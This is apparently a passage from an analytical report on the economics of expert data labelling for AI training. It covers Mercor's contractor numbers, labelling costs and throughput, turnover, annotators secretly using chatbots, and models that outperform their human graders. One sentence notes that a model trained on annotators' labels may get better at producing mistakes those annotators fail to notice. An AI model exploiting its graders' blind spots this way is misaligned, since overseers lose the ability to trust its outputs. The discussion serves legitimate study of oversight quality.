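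Some workers still compare and grade. The same copywriter's next job was to evaluate chatbot conversations against set criteria, and other workers graded rubrics that colleagues had written. The interviews don't measure what share of spending goes to each kind of work, and people who agree to talk to a reporter may not be typical.

Time pressure can also lead specialists to hand their work to a model. A retail specialist had to write requests that a model couldn't handle. After the time allowed for each request fell from eight hours to three and a half, she started asking chatbots to make her requests harder, then had another chatbot check whether they sounded machine-written. A developer who pays specialist rates for prompts and rubrics may therefore get some that a model wrote.

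## The limited supply of qualified experts

Collecting three expert labels for each of a million comparisons, at 20 minutes per label, takes a million hours, or a year's full-time work for 500 people. A platform with tens of thousands of contractors could supply that many hours, but few people can judge a comparison that requires following a derivation in general relativity. Most of those who can already have jobs, and higher pay doesn't reduce the time they need for each label.

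### 200 people at five hours a week

Suppose 200 people in a subfield are each willing to label for five hours a week. Their output is

Comparisons per week = people × hours each / (labels per comparison × hours per label)

If each comparison needs three labels and each label takes 20 minutes, experts working a combined 1,000 hours a week can finish 1,000 comparisons a week. At that rate, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons takes ten weeks, and one of a million takes about 19 years.

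Experts complete fewer comparisons when the material is longer. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, experts compared finished pieces of work from their own occupations, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The last row of the table below uses the 20,000-word agent records from the earlier cost example.

| Material | Time per label | Comparisons per week, three labels each |
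|---|---|---|
| Hard question with two long answers | 20 minutes | 1,000 |
| Work products like those in *GDPval* | 1 hour | 333 |
| Two agent records of 20,000 words each | 2 hours 47 minutes | 120 |

The simplest way to get more comparisons from the same experts is to buy one label per comparison instead of three, which triples the number of comparisons. This is usually the better plan for training data anyway when an expert's label costs more than producing the comparison.

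Another way to get more labels from the same experts is to cut the time they spend on each one. By the (2p − 1)² rule, halving the time per label is worthwhile if an expert who was right 90% of the time is still right at least 78% of the time. Some companies do this. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) cites a 2025 Guardian report about a rater of Google's AI products whose limit for reading, fact-checking and rating about 500 words fell from 30 minutes to 15. Reading 500 words takes roughly two minutes, so the cut removed more than half of her time for checking.

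Higher pay should attract more hours, but the extra hours can be very expensive if everyone gets the new rate. Suppose a 20% raise brings 10% more hours. The 200 experts now work a total of 1,100 hours a week at $108 an hour instead of 1,000 at $90, and the weekly wage bill rises from $90,000 to $118,800. That increase works out to $288 for each extra hour. At 20 minutes per label, the average label costs $36, but each additional one costs $96. A crowdworker earning $12 an hour would cost $4 for the same 20 minutes, so an additional expert label costs 24 times as much as a crowdworker's, although the expert's hourly wage is only 9 times as high. The 10% increase in hours is an assumption. A larger increase would make the extra hours cheaper, but the number of qualified specialists would still limit the supply.

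### Mercor's 30,000 contractors and five million experts

Mercor's public figures differ by a factor of more than 100. Foody (2026), Mercor's co-founder and chief executive, claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company's network has more than five million experts "getting paid to train frontier AI models". *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) repeats the number.

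Far fewer people are actually working. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week, according to the article by 科技迷M, a Chinese translation of *You Could Be Next* from The Verge and New York Magazine. The opening of that story also appears in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*. In July 2026, Human Resources Director, citing The New York Times, reported that more than 30,000 contractors together earned more than $4 million a day. Split among five million people, that would be 80 cents each a day, so the five million figure presumably includes everyone who ever signed up or completed a job.

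The payments are plausible. Riley reports that Mercor's annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June, or about $5.5 million a day. Contractors would receive 73% of that revenue, slightly more than the 60% to 70% that Sacra estimates. The headcount may be out of date, since Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) already gave 30,000 in February.

At Mercor's average rate of $90 an hour, $4 million a day pays for about 44,000 hours of work, or an hour and a half per contractor (roughly ten hours a week). If every contractor could label every comparison, they would finish the million-hour project in 23 days.

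The work covers many professions. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States alone. If Mercor's contractors were spread evenly over them, each occupation would have fewer than 40 people, enough for about 390 triple-labelled comparisons a week. Contractors are surely spread unevenly, with many more in common professions and fewer in rare ones.

Foody told Advisor Perspectives that Mercor plans to grow its contractor base "by many orders of magnitude". Two orders of magnitude would mean three million active contractors. Recruiting that many may be possible for professional work in general, but a small field can't grow faster than universities and hospitals train people for it.

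### Screening, turnover and work done by chatbots

According to Contrary Research, Mercor uses an AI voice agent to conduct a 20-minute video interview about each candidate's résumé and skills, and some roles also require a written analysis of a model's answers. Candidates can retake the interview up to three times. A copywriter in the article by 科技迷M says that those who get an offer sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software.

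An interview can show whether someone knows the subject, but it doesn't measure how accurately they label. If a specialist is right 90% of the time, measuring that accuracy to within six percentage points takes about 100 comparisons with known answers. At 20 minutes each, the comparisons take 33 hours. That costs $3,000 at $90 an hour and takes almost seven weeks if the specialist works five hours a week. A developer with a small pool would struggle to test everyone this way.

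The evidence on turnover is anecdotal, but in every account projects ended, and in two of them the same or similar work resumed at lower pay. The copywriter's first project stopped after two days, and a supervisor canceled it a few days later. A contractor told Business Insider that one project had closed and a similar one had replaced it at $10 less per hour. Wilkins's *Short Changed* describes companies such as Mercor ending thousands of contracts and restarting the work at much lower rates. A vendor can replace people who leave in a large profession, but in a field with 200 willing people, losing 2% each week without replacing them would leave about 70 after a year.

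Vendors forbid annotators to use AI and say the monitoring software is partly meant to catch it. In the 科技迷M article, staff at data companies say that filtering out AI-generated work is a constant struggle. Nobody seems to have published a rate of fraud or AI use among specialists, so developers have to estimate it from their own checks.

If specialists who are right 90% of the time on their own secretly copied just a fifth of their labels from a model that is right 75% of the time, overall accuracy would fall to 87% and each label would carry 14% less information on average. Worse, the copied labels would repeat the model's mistakes, which the developer hired the specialists to find.

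Time records can be wrong too. One screenwriter in the 科技迷M article turned off the timer while reading instructions, and kept working unpaid after a task had passed its limit, for fear of losing the job. A developer who plans from such logs will underestimate how long a careful judgment takes.

### Shortage and surplus in one market

Demand for expert work is growing. Handshake, a recruiting company that now also supplies training data, passed $1 billion in annualized revenue in April 2026, up from $550 million at the start of the year, according to Human Resources Director. Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's xAI cut more than 500 data labelers in September 2025 while shifting toward better-paid specialists. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* describes Mercor's plans to win more customers in Asia, including Chinese model developers,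 who would compete for some of the same experts.

High advertised pay at one moment doesn't show that pay is rising, even for listings so narrow that a shortage seems inevitable. Human Resources Director mentions one such listing for a physicist specializing in general relativity and another for a physician with experience of Rwandan primary care. Mercor's averages show no clear trend, since the $95 an hour that Foody gave in September 2025 lies between the two 2026 figures of $90 and $110. A better test of shortage would follow the rate for one rare specialty over several years, but no such series seems to be public.

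Many other professionals are looking for work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists people facing layoffs, underemployed writers, employees with side jobs and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Futurism describes an automotive journalist who lost a job in 2024 and a video editor who captions and rates clips for Mercor. On Handshake's job site, postings fell by more than 16% in the year to August 2025, while applications per job rose by 26%, according to 科技迷M.

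That article also describes workers on the copywriter's second project stopping whatever they were doing to claim new tasks until none were left. On the next project, the copywriter did harder work for $8 less per hour. Vendors couldn't offer such terms if they were short of copywriters.

The shortage and the surplus involve different people, so unemployed copywriters can't make up for a shortage of cardiologists. A developer hiring for a rare subject needs to know how many applicants pass its own labelling test and how many hours they will work, and a platform's total membership doesn't show either.

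### When the model is better than its grader

More experts won't help much if the model already knows more than they do. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and choose tests. It worked through 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the results:

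| | Difficult journal cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Physicians with textbooks and internet search | 36% | — |
| Physicians without reference materials | 22% | — |
| Physicians, reference materials not stated | — | 47% |

박, citing TechCrunch, notes that the physicians were generalists and internists, while hospitals send such cases to specialists or teams. The study therefore doesn't show that the system outperforms the best available human grader. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the test was a simulation and did not establish patient outcomes.

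The physicians had to find the diagnosis, whereas an annotator only has to choose between two. Suppose one is right and the other wrong, and anyone who can solve the case picks correctly. Then

2p − 1 = a + (1 − a) × v

Here p is the accuracy of the label and a is the chance that the physician can solve the case alone. The value v describes how well a physician who can't solve it recognizes the right diagnosis on seeing it. It is 1 for someone who always recognizes it, 0 for someone who guesses, and negative for someone whom the wrong diagnosis tends to persuade. With a at 0.36, the formula gives:

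| v | Accuracy of the label | Information, relative to a perfect label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 46% |
| 0 | 68% | 13% |
| −0.5 | 52% | 0.2% |

A weak solver can therefore be a useful judge or an almost useless one, depending on v, which the Microsoft study didn't measure. If the two pools differ in v, a developer can't determine which is better value from their diagnostic scores alone.

Judging stays easier than solving when an answer contains something the annotator can verify. A physician who would never have thought of a rare disease can look it up and see whether it explains the test results. Anyone can multiply two numbers to check a proposed factorization, even if finding the factors took a computer months.

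The advantage shrinks when the main fault is an omission. A contract that lacks an important clause may read well, and an annotator who doesn't know the clause was necessary won't notice it's missing. The advantage also shrinks when the evidence arrives late, as with a treatment plan whose effects take years to appear. Training can lower v too, because a language model that learns from annotators' labels may get better at producing mistakes those annotators don't notice.

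Once a model may know more than its graders, their agreement with it stops being a reliable measure of its quality. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models marked student projects that teaching assistants had already graded. Four of them show the problem:

| Model | Average mark, compared with the assistants' (out of 100) | Correlation with the assistants' marks |
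|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 41.2 points lower | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48.1 points lower | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.2 points lower | 0.69 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 6.3 points lower | 0.46 |

Haiku's marks were closest to the assistants' on average, but Opus came closest to ranking the projects as they did. The ranking matters more for preference labels, since a judge that takes 41 points off every project still picks the same winner. The stronger models' low marks could reflect real faults that the assistants missed, or they could be mistakes, because the models had no report on whether the students' code ran. A model that found more real faults than the assistants would appear less accurate, because the assistants' marks were the reference.

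The same ambiguity affects the lawyers in JudgmentBench. When Yang and colleagues had models compare the legal answers, the rankings from GPT-5.4-mini had an average correlation of 0.611 with the lawyers', against 0.375 for the larger GPT-5.4. Either the larger model's rankings were less accurate or they reflected differences that the lawyers missed, and with 30 tasks some of the gap may be due to chance. More labels from similar lawyers wouldn't show which model ranked the answers better.

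Microsoft avoided this problem by scoring each diagnosis against a known answer. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, which presented an earlier version of the system, explains that the answers came from published case records. The researchers could therefore measure 83% accuracy even though the physicians reached only 36%.

### Checks that replace the expert's verdict

A developer can also have experts write automated checks instead of labelling answers themselves. For code, an engineer writes tests and a computer runs them on every answer. If a problem with good tests takes five hours to prepare, the 200 people in the earlier example produce 200 problems a week. At 80 answers per problem, that gives 16,000 judged answers, compared with 2,000 from triple-labelled comparisons. But the tests cover only what the engineer thought to test, and they don't show whether another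 engineer could maintain the code.

In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language, including proofs too long or difficult for an available mathematician to follow. Someone who understands the subject still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but this usually takes much less time than reading the proof. The checker also can't determine whether the proof is clear or the theorem is worth proving.

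Some parts of professional work allow similar checks. *MKA* (2026) tests AI agents on complete professional tasks, using criteria such as computed values, tolerances and required fields. Human experts agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer met these criteria (kappa 0.996), so a second expert adds little. An AI agent used as an automatic rater disagreed with the experts' majority on 3.8% of criteria.

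If those errors were independent, an answer with 13 criteria would have a 40% chance of at least one wrong verdict. But most of the errors wouldn't change which of two answers wins. The automatic rater also wasn't much more lenient or strict than humans overall, since both passed nearly the same share of criteria by weight.

More open-ended work is harder to reduce to a single grading standard. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts wrote their own grading criteria for the same questions. Their lists averaged 10.7 criteria, and two experts' lists typically differed in length by 3.6. A model's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.54, about as closely as independent experts' scores correlated with one another. An automatic grader can save experts' time, but it can't resolve their disagreement over the criteria.

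### Experts with a model's help

The remaining option is to give experts better tools so that they produce more useful labels per hour. In the diagnostic test, for example, physicians solved 22% of the difficult cases unaided and 36% with textbooks and internet search. If they guessed between two diagnoses whenever they couldn't solve the case, reference materials would make each label 2.7 times as informative. A developer short of experts would therefore get more information per expert hour, as long as searching made each label take less than 2.7 times as long.

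A model can also do part of the grading. OpenAI trained an automated grader for *GDPval* that agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If ties are ignored and mistakes are independent, these rates imply that each expert was right about 82% of the time and the grader about 75%. An expert label would then carry as much information as 1.7 labels from the grader but take more than an hour to produce. However, the grader imitates experts, so it needs their labels for training and may repeat mistakes the experts share.

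Asking an expert to approve a model's grade is faster than asking for an independent one, but approval is weaker evidence. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, experts found 96% of the automated grading acceptable or mainly acceptable, even though their own scores correlated only moderately with it. The experts had graded the answers before seeing the model's scores, which gave the researchers a record of their independent judgments. A developer could have experts grade a random sample this way and ask them only to approve or reject the model's grades for the rest.

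When the model is much more accurate than the expert, letting the expert overrule it freely would make the labels worse. If the errors of MAI-DxO and of a physician with reference materials were independent, only the physician would be right on 6% of the difficult cases, and only the system would be right on 53%. Even if the physician knew exactly when to overrule the system, accuracy would rise only from 83% to 89%. The physician's time is better spent on checks that don't require solving the whole case, such as whether the system misread a laboratory result or proposed a disease that the patient's biopsy rules out.
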